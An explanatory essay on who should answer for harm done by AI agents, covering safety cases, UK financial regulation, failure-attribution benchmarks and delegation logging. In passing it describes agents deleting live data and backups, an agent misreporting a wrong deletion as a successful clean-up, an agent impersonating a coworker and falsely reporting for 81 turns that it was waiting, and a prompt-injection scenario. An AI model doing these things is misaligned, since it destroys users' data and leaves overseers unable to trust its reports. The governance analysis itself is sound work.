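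The chief data officer also needs a rough estimate of the remaining risk. If agents wrongly delete customer data four times a year and restoration fails once in 50 attempts, the company should expect 4 × 1/50 = 0.08 unrecoverable losses a year, or about one every 12 years. But this assumes that the backups survive the deletion. The fix at PocketOS removed both the live database and the backups. If one in four wrong deletions also removed the backups, the company could expect about one unrecoverable loss a year, however well its staff rehearsed restoring data.

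The figure of one in 50 needs evidence too. As with test tickets before a release, a short run of successes proves little. Twelve successful monthly drills could not rule out a failure rate as high as 22%. To be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 50, the database manager would need about 150 successful drills, or roughly three a week for a year. Before any data disappears, the chief data officer can pay for automated drills, accept a larger risk, or take away the agents' right to delete, and can explain that decision afterwards.

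### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had already drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

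The Nimrod aircraft had flown for 30 years, so those involved widely assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% were unclassified. Consultants' fees exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the result as "paper safety". He complained of obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that covered only process. He had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The name may matter because someone writing a safety case is already looking for reasons to call the system safe.

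A year without data loss doesn't prove that an agent can't lose data, though companies are tempted to treat it as proof. A long safety document is no longer a sign that anybody thought hard about it, since a language model can produce 200 pages of plausible argument in minutes. An outcome owner should at least be able to name the weakest sub-claim in the safety argument without looking it up.

Many of the inquiry's 84 recommendations aimed to make responsibility clearer, and the government accepted almost all of them, according to another Haddon-Cave speech (*Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary). UK military aviation now has "duty holders" at three levels, from local commanders up to the head of each service. A duty holder answers personally for the risk to life from flying in their area, whether it comes from the design, the maintenance or the crew. They must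 reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If they cannot make it tolerable, they must refer it to a more senior duty holder, and they can stop the flying.

The National Health Service in England applies a similar idea to harm from software. The standard DCB0129 covers the makers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy them. Both require a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer. The officer must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management, so the person who judges a risk to patients knows something about treating them. The officer's scope is narrower than a duty holder's, because each safety case concerns one system.

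### Senior managers and reasonable steps

The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis had damaged confidence in the oversight of banks, according to the Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of their responsibilities. Regulators also require the firm to assign certain responsibilities to one of its senior managers. One covers the risk that criminals use the firm for financial crime, and another covers the protection of clients' money. These come close to outcome classes, because the manager stays responsible whichever team or computer system causes a problem.

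A bad outcome starts the inquiry, but the manager is liable only if the regulator shows that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

A 2023 case gives some idea of what the regulators expect. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready for the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system. The move left many customers unable to use their accounts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks past cases about IT systems are a partial guide for AI, and that senior managers must at least consider carefully what a new AI tool is for.

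As Addleshaw Goddard points out, the regulators have not prescribed a senior manager responsibility for AI, so each firm has to work out who is accountable. Existing responsibilities narrow this gap. The manager who answers for financial crime, for example, can answer for it when an agent opens an account for a money launderer, whereas a manager "for AI" would have to understand every kind of harm an agent could do. As Finn, Stringer and Nakvi observe in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, the regime has never required senior managers to carry out every activity themselves. It therefore doesn't depend on a human having made each decision.

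In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. David Geale, an FCA executive director, had told the committee that individuals were "on the hook" for such harm, the software vendor Aveni reports. Some in the industry thought it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand. The FCA disagreed and considers it reasonable to expect some understanding, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026).

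The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, found that the regulatory framework "remains sound" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, 2026). According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the review also predicted increasing pressure on the Senior Managers Regime as AI systems start to act on behalf of firms and customers.

On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability as one of the three main topics. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). On 24 November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that the business and its senior managers remain responsible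 for meeting the firm's obligations (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). The FCA worries most about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026).

A senior manager therefore knows they will have to answer for an agent, but has little official guidance on how much checking is enough. A safety case would help, because it records what the manager knew at the time, what they did about it and which risk they chose to accept. A bill before Parliament would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements. In July, Simmons & Simmons expected the bill to become law by the end of the year (*SMCR+ View*, 2026).

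### Who signs the developers' risk reports

The largest AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their own models. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework calls for one before the general release of a model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities, and a governance body within the company decides whether it is adequate. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group advises, and the chief executive or a designee accepts the remaining risk.

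Anthropic organises its risk reports by outcome. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a report every three to six months covering all its public models and some internal ones, instead of one for each release. In each report, Anthropic examines each kind of catastrophe separately, including biological and chemical weapons and sabotage by the AI itself, and states how much risk remains after its precautions and whether the benefits justify that risk.

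Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. This stricter rule makes sense because the argument resembles the excuse Thompson rejected, that someone else would have done it anyway. The chief executive and the officer both sign off, which departs from the RACI rule of one accountable person, and both answer for every kind of catastrophe on the list.

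An owner's sign-off is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk that its models could automate research to be very low. The evaluation organisation METR found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 of the company's own staff, because the model had become too capable for most of the tests. Staff know the model well, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Anthropic conceded that ruling out the risk now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

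The blogger thezvi (2026), who had been sceptical of the whole exercise, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 report disclosed alarming facts it could have kept to itself. People who write a document only to get it signed tend to leave such facts out, so the report was probably not another Nimrod safety case, despite its 186 pages.

### Safety cases that change with the data

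A safety case describes a system on the day someone signs it, and agents change faster than aircraft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when to update a case after deployment as a question that still needed research. Lee and colleagues propose a living safety case, which ties its claims to "safety performance indicators" with acceptable bounds set in advance.

In the customer-data example, if a restoration drill failed, the system would mark the claim about restoring data as unsupported, alert the database manager and the chief data officer, and suspend the agents' right to delete until a drill succeeded. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method called ReASSURE, which identifies the parts of a case that a change affects, so that staff can renew the evidence for those parts and leave the rest. Changing the backup supplier,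 for instance, would reopen the claims about backups but not the one about the register.

Many companies don't have such an owner yet. In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) describe an agent built by staff without engineering training in the legal department of a large aerospace company. The agent came to handle sensitive work, but when someone asked how anyone would find out if it stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody knew. Levy and Berger suggest scheduled checks of whatever an agent depends on, including whether it still has a valid owner, since people change jobs. Their prototype reached the expected verdict in all six test scenarios, including one where the agent had no owner. But they wrote the scenarios themselves, and the prototype is a chatbot that can degrade in the same ways as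 the agents it checks.

Monitoring should run independently of the agent, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends, because an agent that deletes the wrong table after mistaking it for a copy will report a successful clean-up. Most monitors only show whether the system has broken a limit and don't estimate how likely a failure is, according to *CUBICS* (2026), so twelve drills without a violation look the same as 150. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) found that most research on monitoring describes a local safeguard without connecting it to a complete safety argument.

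If software revised the safety case every night, the chief data officer's signature would soon be on a text she had never read. It seems better to let software update the evidence but require a new signature whenever somebody changes a claim, a bound or a control.

### A harm nobody listed

Engineers in older industries try to list every hazard before a system goes into operation. Lee and colleagues consider this infeasible for AI, because people discover many of its capabilities and risks only by testing it in realistic conditions. Outcome ownership works fairly well even when the cause is unexpected. If an agent destroys customer data in a way that nobody put in the hazard log, the chief data officer still has to answer for it.

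Assigning owners by class of outcome works less well when the harm is of an unexpected kind. Suppose an agent that plans warehouse shifts gives the same few people every night shift for months. The company listed data loss, fraud and injury, but not unfair treatment of staff, so no one owns the harm. Someone senior, probably the chief operating officer, therefore needs to own everything that is not on the list. That person can't write a safety case for a harm no one has imagined, but they can collect complaints and near misses, assign each new kind of harm to an owner within, say, a week, and answer for any they should have noticed but didn't.

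### An owner who cannot stop the work

The chief data officer probably doesn't manage the teams that build the agents. If the sales department gives its agent the right to delete customer records, she may find out only from a warning sign or after records have been lost. Without any authority over those teams, she could easily become a moral crumple zone. Like a duty holder, she needs to be able to stop the dangerous activity by cutting off an agent's access to customer data, but she doesn't need to run the sales department.

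If an agent has eight outcome owners, any one of them could halt it, and none of them gains anything from its work. An owner who answers only for lost data has an incentive to refuse a useful agent over a tiny risk. Someone who also answers for the benefits has to be able to overrule her, and should then sign to accept the risk in her place.

### Harms with two owners

Outcome classes can also conflict. Suppose a company erases a customer's records at her request. The next day an agent deletes the database by mistake, and staff restore last week's backup, which still contains her records. The restore repairs the data loss that one owner answers for, but it causes a privacy breach that another owner answers for.

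The conflict begins earlier, when the company decides how long to keep its backups. Keeping them for 90 days instead of 30 gives staff more time to notice a wrong change, but leaves more old data for a thief to find. Neither owner can settle this fairly, because each answers for only one side of it. A manager above them both should choose the period and record the reasons. During an incident, whoever hears of the harm first could take charge until that manager decides otherwise, so that the customer doesn't have to wait while two departments discuss who is responsible.

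Broader classes of outcome would reduce these conflicts. But a single owner of "harm to customers" would have to understand databases, pricing and fraud, and would end up delegating most of the work to the eight people the company was trying to do without.

### Good and bad luck

At an expected rate of 0.08 unrecoverable losses a year, a careful chief data officer has about a 21% chance of at least one loss during a three-year term. A careless one who lets the rate rise to five times that still has about a 30% chance of finishing the term without a loss. A company that judged owners only by results would therefore punish some careful owners and congratulate some careless ones.

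The "reasonable steps" test deals with part of this problem by separating the duty to repair from the penalty. Whoever owns the outcome must explain the loss and put it right even if they did everything well, but should lose a bonus or a job only for what they did badly. Judging them on their conduct may also improve their decisions, since psychologists have found that people tend to weigh evidence more carefully when they expect to justify how they decided.

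Hindsight makes the test harder to apply, because a warning that looked minor in March can look glaring after a loss in June. Limits that the company agreed beforehand give the inquiry a firmer standard. If the limit for noticing a planted error was 10 days, one went unnoticed for 12, and the chief data officer did nothing about it, she failed in her duty. The company can tell her so before it loses any records.

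## Whether a failure can be traced to an owner

A unit of ownership is useful only if people can match a failure to it, and the amount of evidence this takes differs greatly among the five units. When a company makes its chief data officer responsible for customer data, everyone knows who must answer if the data disappears. If every decision had its own owner instead, someone would first have to work out which of the agent's decisions lost the data.

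Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a failed run. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs for which a method names the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share for which it names the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can name the wrong step but the right agent, because one agent may act many times in a run.

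### Finding the step that went wrong

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents to suit the question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs four specialist agents.

Three experts read the logs and labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. They looked for the decisive error, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and chose the earliest if there were several. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes a run, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

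Zhang and colleagues then gave the task to the language model GPT-4o. It named the right agent most often (53.5% of the time) when it saw the whole log at once, and the right step most often (14.2%) when it went through the log one step at a time. On the short runs from algorithm-built teams, GPT-4o found the right step less often than random guessing would have when it read the whole log at once. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step-level accuracy fell to almost zero.

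One reason may be that the logs leave out what each agent saw before it acted. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the agents' outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems. It includes the instructions, messages and tool results that each agent received, and investigators can rerun the systems.

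The best method they tested picks out suspicious steps and re-runs the system from those points to check them. When given the correct answer to the task, it named the right agent in 66.7% of runs and the right step in 33.3%. Without the answer, the figures fell to 60.6% and 27.6%. These lower figures may be closer to what a company could expect, since it often knows that a result was wrong without knowing the right one. Fuller logs help. A similar method without re-runs found the right step in 30% of runs with the complete record, and in 17% when Chen and colleagues hid the inputs and the system description.

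Later results are mixed, though better search seems to have helped more than better models. *FALAT* (2026), which searches along the dependencies between steps, reached 46.0% step-level accuracy on runs from algorithm-built teams and 29.1% on runs from hand-built ones. Its agent-level accuracy was 68.0% and 73.0%, respectively. In October, *ReCast* (2026) tried the simple step-by-step method on both benchmarks with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and found the exact step in 11% to 32% of cases.

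Early mistakes are the hardest to find. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, accuracy at identifying the decisive step was 52% when that step came late and 8% when it came early. Most mistakes also seem to come early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs in full, and it placed the typical fault less than a fifth of the way through.

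### Which step deserves the blame

Suppose one agent invents a supplier's delivery time at step 3, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through at step 5. The first agent is to blame under the Who&When definition, because correcting step 3 would have prevented the failure. TraceElephant defines the decisive step as the point at which failure becomes inevitable. The checker is to blame under that definition, because the run could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. If the two agents have different owners, the choice of definition determines which owner is held responsible, although Thompson's test for officials would not excuse either of them.

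Some failures have no obvious decisive step. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The renaming, the misdirected message and the failure to stop and check all contributed.

The labels can also miss a cause. Wang and colleagues searched the raw Who&When logs and found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter at the model's provider had crashed the orchestrator. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The experts who labeled these runs mostly blamed one of the other agents. Some of the runs may have been bound to fail anyway because of an earlier mistake, but an inquiry based on the labels would never have led to the person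 responsible for the surrounding software.

Who&When Pro, a larger successor, avoids disputed labels by planting one error in each of 12,326 runs, so the origin of each failure is known. However, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the data that may let a model spot the planted error without following the run.

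Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object in general to attributing failures by reading transcripts, because a transcript can show what happened before a failure but not what caused it. To test a cause, they would restore the run to an earlier point, change only the suspected part of what the agent had seen, and let the agent continue.

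Restoring a run accurately is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested apparently identical snapshots of 24 states, using tools that failed at random. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator, and saving it removed every difference. The final results matched even before the fix, so an investigator who compared only results would have missed the problem. A company would also need a safe copy of its systems so that a rerun doesn't repeat real actions, such as emailing a customer.

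*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lets software propose a cause and accepts a tentative label for minor failures, but it sensibly requires a named person to decide the cause before anyone uses it to assign responsibility within an organisation. At the accuracies above, a company that skipped this step would regularly discipline the wrong people.

### One log, two managers

Even a reader who knows which step caused the harm may not know whose request led to that step. Suppose a sales manager asks the company's shared agent to summarise the quarter's sales and post the summary to all staff. At about the same time, an HR manager asks it to check the salary list against the staff directory. The agent uses one login for both jobs, and its log looks like this.

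| Entry | Time | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01 | Read the quarter's sales figures |
| 2 | 10:02 | Read the salary list |
| 3 | 10:03 | Read the staff directory |
| 4 | 10:04 | Posted a table of names and salaries to all staff |

Entries 2, 3 and 4 may belong to the HR manager's task, with the agent publishing its findings without being asked. Or perhaps the agent thought salaries belonged in a report on sales performance, in which case entries 1, 2 and 4 belong to the sales manager's task. It may also have mixed up the two jobs, reading the salaries for one manager and posting them for the other. The log would be the same in all three cases. With two possible managers for each of four entries, there are 2⁴ = 16 assignments, or 14 if each manager must have at least one entry. Common sense rules out many of them, but it doesn't settle which manager's task included the entry that did the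 damage.

An ordinary log records which account acted, what it did, when, and with what result. A trace, a label that software attaches to connected calls, adds which action led to which. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that whenever neither records whose authority the agent was using, an investigator can reassign entries from one person to another without contradicting the log, so more entries of the same kind don't help identify the right person.

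Traces also don't reliably mark where one person's task ends. A trace can contain work for several people, and the record of one task can be split across many unconnected traces. In Mishra and Sharad's simulation, a task in which an agent read from several tools in parallel typically broke into 35 unconnected pieces, and one with many retries broke into 55.

They propose recording the delegation when the agent acts. A gateway between the agent and its tools gives each delegation an identifier, links it to a logged-in person, and attaches it to every tool call. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the new delegation refers back to the old one. If the identifier is missing, the gateway records the delegator as unknown. In the salary example, entry 4 would carry the identifier of one manager's request, which would settle the argument.

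To see how badly investigators do without it, Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a task's events in the parallel-reading workflow and 4% in the one with retries. It recovered all of them in a workflow with several cooperating agents, but only because the simulation happened to give each task one connected trace. A hybrid method that also grouped events close together in time usually found all of a task's events. But the recovery score does not penalise a method for including other people's events, which is the danger in the salary example.

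The gateway scored perfectly on every event it handled, but this follows from its design, so its overhead is more informative. In a small trial with real tool calls, the extra fields added 247 bytes to the existing 341 per event, and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

An action that bypasses the gateway leaves no such record. The identifier also shows only whose authority the agent used. If hidden instructions on a web page had caused the agent to post the salaries, the record would still lead to one of the managers, who would have to show that the instructions came from somewhere else.

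### How much of the chain survives

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well a log preserves a delegation chain. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the auditor can recover, counting back from the software that acted towards the person until a link is missing.

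Suppose that in the salary example the agent had passed the last three actions to a sub-agent, and that it had mixed up the two jobs. The company has begun to record delegations, but the records have gaps.

| Entry | True chain, starting from the software that acted | Links in the log | Depth recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent, sales manager | Both | 2 |
| 2 | Sub-agent, agent, HR manager | All three | 3 |
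| 3 | Sub-agent, agent, HR manager | Sub-agent and HR manager | 1 |
| 4 | Sub-agent, agent, sales manager | Sub-agent and agent | 2 |

Two of the four chains are complete, so completeness is 50%. The average depth is (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 2, compared with a true average of 2.75.

Neither number reflects that entry 4 lacks the name everybody wants. Entry 3 scores only 1 because its middle link is missing, but the log names the HR manager, and task ownership requires nothing more. A company that treats whoever assigns a task as its owner should therefore also count the actions that have a person's name attached, which here is three out of four. Average depth also depends on chain length, so recovering five links out of ten scores higher than recovering a complete chain of two. Nian and colleagues use depth only to describe the quality of an audit and leave it out of their test of whether a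 system is auditable.

In practice, the top of the chain is most likely to be missing. A tool built by some of the same researchers checks each call before it runs and signs the record, adding a median of 8.3 milliseconds. It records which software acted and in which session, but only part of the chain above them.

Nian and colleagues also show that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a policy requires HR's approval before anyone publishes salary data. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent broke the rule. The policy's owner therefore has to decide, when writing the rule, what the log must record.

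### Dividing responsibility into shares

Instead of looking for one culprit, an organisation could use the record to divide responsibility. Hu and colleagues start with each party's causal contribution:

contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, given the same run without that party's relevant decisions)

A party then gets a share in proportion to its contribution, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The rest goes to the institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring, and the shares add up to one.

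Suppose the salary leak had a 40% chance of happening. That chance would have been zero if the deployer had not let the agent post to all staff, 10% if the platform provider had kept different users' work apart, and 20% if the sales manager had written a more precise request. The contributions are therefore 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to 0.9, more than the 0.4 risk itself, because the leak needed several things to go wrong and the formula counts at least half of the risk against each party.

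These numbers fix only the ratio between the deployer's, provider's and manager's shares, 4:3:2. If the institutions' share is 10%, the deployer gets 40%, the provider 30% and the manager 20%. If it is 55%, those three shares halve. The formula does not determine which split is right, since it defines the institutions' share as whatever the others leave. It also treats foreseeability as all or nothing, so a provider that narrowly persuades an inquiry that it could not have foreseen the mix-up goes from a large share to none.

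Hu and colleagues add a further set of weights. They rate each party on several dimensions, such as law, standards and professional duty, and use these weights to combine the ratings into one share. A party rated 0.6 for law and 0.2 for professional duty has a share of 0.52 if law has 80% of the weight and professional duty has 20%. Swapping those weights lowers the share to 0.28, although none of the facts have changed.

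Choosing the weights means deciding how much each kind of duty ought to count, which a better causal estimate can't settle. Hu and colleagues leave the weights to the people who govern each field, and argue that writing them down exposes disagreements that would otherwise stay hidden. This is a good reason to publish the weights, but it does not show that any particular set is fair. Weights are easier to defend if the parties accept them before anything goes wrong, when nobody yet knows who will benefit from them.

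The contributions are also hard to measure, since they depend on what would have happened in a run that never took place. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that estimates, partway through a run, how likely the agent is to fail. In one web-browsing test, it estimated a 51% risk of failure for a group of runs with badly aimed searches. The researchers then held the search skill's developer partly responsible for not setting the skill's boundaries. That may be reasonable, but it was their own judgement rather than a result from the monitor, and they did not quantify anyone's share.

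### What each owner needs from the record

| Unit of ownership | What an investigator must know to find the owner |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which step caused the failure, and who approved it |
| Task | Whose delegation the action belonged to |
| Configuration | Which version of the agent was running |
| Policy | Which rule applied to the action, and in which version |
| Outcome class | What kind of harm occurred |

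Decision ownership relies on the weakest evidence. Even if every approval is signed, the log shows only who approved something, and the best method on TraceElephant would misidentify the step that caused the failure in two runs out of three. Task ownership avoids this problem because the person who set the task is responsible for all its steps. It requires a delegation record only where people share an agent. If each manager had used a separate agent with its own login, an ordinary log would have been enough.

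When one person released every agent in a run, the version number directly identifies the configuration's owner, provided that it matches the software that was running. It also leads to someone when an outside failure cuts a run short, as when the content filter crashed the Magentic-One orchestrator. If different people released the agents, an investigator still has to work out which agent failed, and current methods get that right about two-thirds of the time. A rule identifier works well for a single forbidden or badly chosen action, but less well when several permitted steps combine to cause harm, because the log then lists several rules.

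The owner of an outcome class is the easiest to find. In the salary example, the person who answers for privacy breaches could have the table taken down at 10:05, while the two managers were still arguing about whose request had caused it. That person still has to learn the cause to prevent the next leak, but doesn't need to be certain about any single run. Although the three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested were often wrong about individual failures, all of them correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures. Someone who owns an outcome or a configuration can use a pattern like that to decide what to fix first, but it would be a poor basis for blaming the person who approved step 31 of one run.

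## Whether the named owner has the power to prevent harm

A company may correctly trace a failure to someone who could not have prevented it. People who recommend naming an owner expect the owner to take more care, while sceptics expect the name to be useful mainly for assigning blame. Bramwell's *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should answer when increasingly autonomous AI systems go wrong.

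### The operators at Three Mile Island

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the system fails. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator, and it can happen by accident or by design.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The plant shut itself down and started its backup pumps, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open and let the reactor's cooling water drain away. Someone had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control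 room showed their position.

The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also argued in its report that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects to an inquiry that concentrates on them. The plant's managers had known about trouble with the pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

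The operators had the power to intervene, but they caused much of the damage by using it without reliable information about the state of the plant. Knight Capital's staff made a similar mistake when they removed the working code from seven servers. An emergency stop is much less useful to an owner who cannot tell what the system is doing.

Elish chose accidents in which the blame fell on operators, so her cases cannot show how often this happens. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports that when a safety document written by AI causes an injury because nobody reviewed it, workers tend to blame leaders and safety teams rather than employees. But workers don't usually decide whom the company disciplines.

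### Explaining a decision the system made

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. In healthcare, the AI was an assistant. It might flag a possible bleed on a scan, but a doctor made the final decision. In finance, it was an arbiter that approved or refused a loan, and a banker then told the customer. In management, it acted as a manager, assigning shifts or making recommendations that staff were expected to follow.

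The doctors and bankers were both accountable, but only the doctors had authority. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations who applied for loans. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only say that he didn't know why and was sorry. Two branch managers had seen refusals that seemed to ignore the cause of a customer's bankruptcy, such as a natural disaster. They had little opportunity to record such circumstances in the system or change the decision.

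Some workers could overrule the AI in principle, but a recruiting director said his team usually went along with its recommendation because "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The right to refuse gives an owner little practical power when only refusals have to be justified.

Each AI role in the study appeared mostly in one industry, so some of the bankers' difficulties may come from banking rather than from the AI's role. Lee and colleagues also spoke only to workers, not to customers or the people who had chosen the systems. The systems were decision-support tools, which give one answer at a time. The gap between authority and accountability could be wider with an agent, since the worker may see only the last of its many decisions.

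In *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied workers in a similar position at a large German bank from 2019 to 2025. Their research included interviews and conversations with 55 loan consultants and 15 customers. Since 2017 the consultants had entered each customer's details and clicked a button marked "make a decision". The AI then granted or rejected the loan, and the consultants could not overrule it. A rejection came with a page of reasons that they often found baffling. One consultant complained that the system had cited an "unstable financial situation" for a person with no debts and an above-average income.

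Many consultants were afraid of looking redundant, so they hid the page and gave reasons of their own, such as a new income threshold caused by inflation. One consultant blamed a customer's credit history and, when the customer said he had no outstanding debts, insisted that there must be an entry the customer did not know about. According to Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which presents the same research, several customers noticed the confusion and some moved to a competitor.

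A customer who receives a false reason cannot correct what caused the rejection. The bank also misses a chance to learn that its experts doubt the system. The loan consultants were answerable in that they gave customers an answer in person, but the answer could not lead to a correction, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider essential to accountability.

The result was better at a biotechnology company where an AI system chose seeds. The staff who had previously sorted them at first deflected questions with vague remarks about seed colour. But they dealt regularly with the same supply-chain managers, who kept asking, and they gradually began using the AI's outputs in their explanations. Mayer and colleagues attribute the difference to this regular contact, since a dissatisfied bank customer usually just leaves. A company could therefore arrange for an owner to answer regularly to people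 who know the work and will ask again.

### When everyone relies on someone else

The loan consultant was one person explaining one decision, but an agent's run usually involves several people, and each hand-over can leave them feeling a little less responsible. SmarterArticles reports that a paper in *Digital Society* calls this gradual loss a "responsibility cascade". The paper offers a conceptual framework and does not measure the effect.

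Even if all five kinds of owner existed, each could reasonably assume that the others were preventing harm, which could leave nobody checking. The employee who assigns a task assumes that someone tested the agent. The person who released it assumes that the policy will block anything serious, and the policy's owner assumes that an approver will read the doubtful requests. The approver assumes that an agent with so many owners must be safe.

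An experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University measured how a label can change people's sense of responsibility. About 1,200 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. According to Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, all the groups saw the same documents with different stated authors. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had written them, and another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had.

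In *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) report that calling the AI an employee led managers to find 18% fewer errors. Managers also attributed 9 percentage points less of the accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the managers passed on more of the work for further review, and the label did not increase the use of AI.

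This gives some support for naming a human owner. If a label can make managers feel less responsible and check less carefully, telling them clearly that the work is theirs might have the opposite effect. The experiment did not test this, though, and it does not show that feeling less responsible caused the managers to miss errors. The managers could also act on what they found, unlike the loan consultants.

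### When people expect to answer for a decision

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the research, psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves judgment only under certain conditions. People think most carefully if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it. It also helps if their questioner is well informed, has views they cannot guess, and cares about how they reached the decision. People tend to give an audience what they know it wants, and they tend to look for reasons why they were right once they have committed themselves.

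A company should therefore name an agent's owner before releasing the agent. An owner appointed afterwards inherits the decision to release it and has strong reasons to defend that decision. The executive who has been pressing for the launch is also a poor choice to question the owner, because the owner will know which answer the executive wants.

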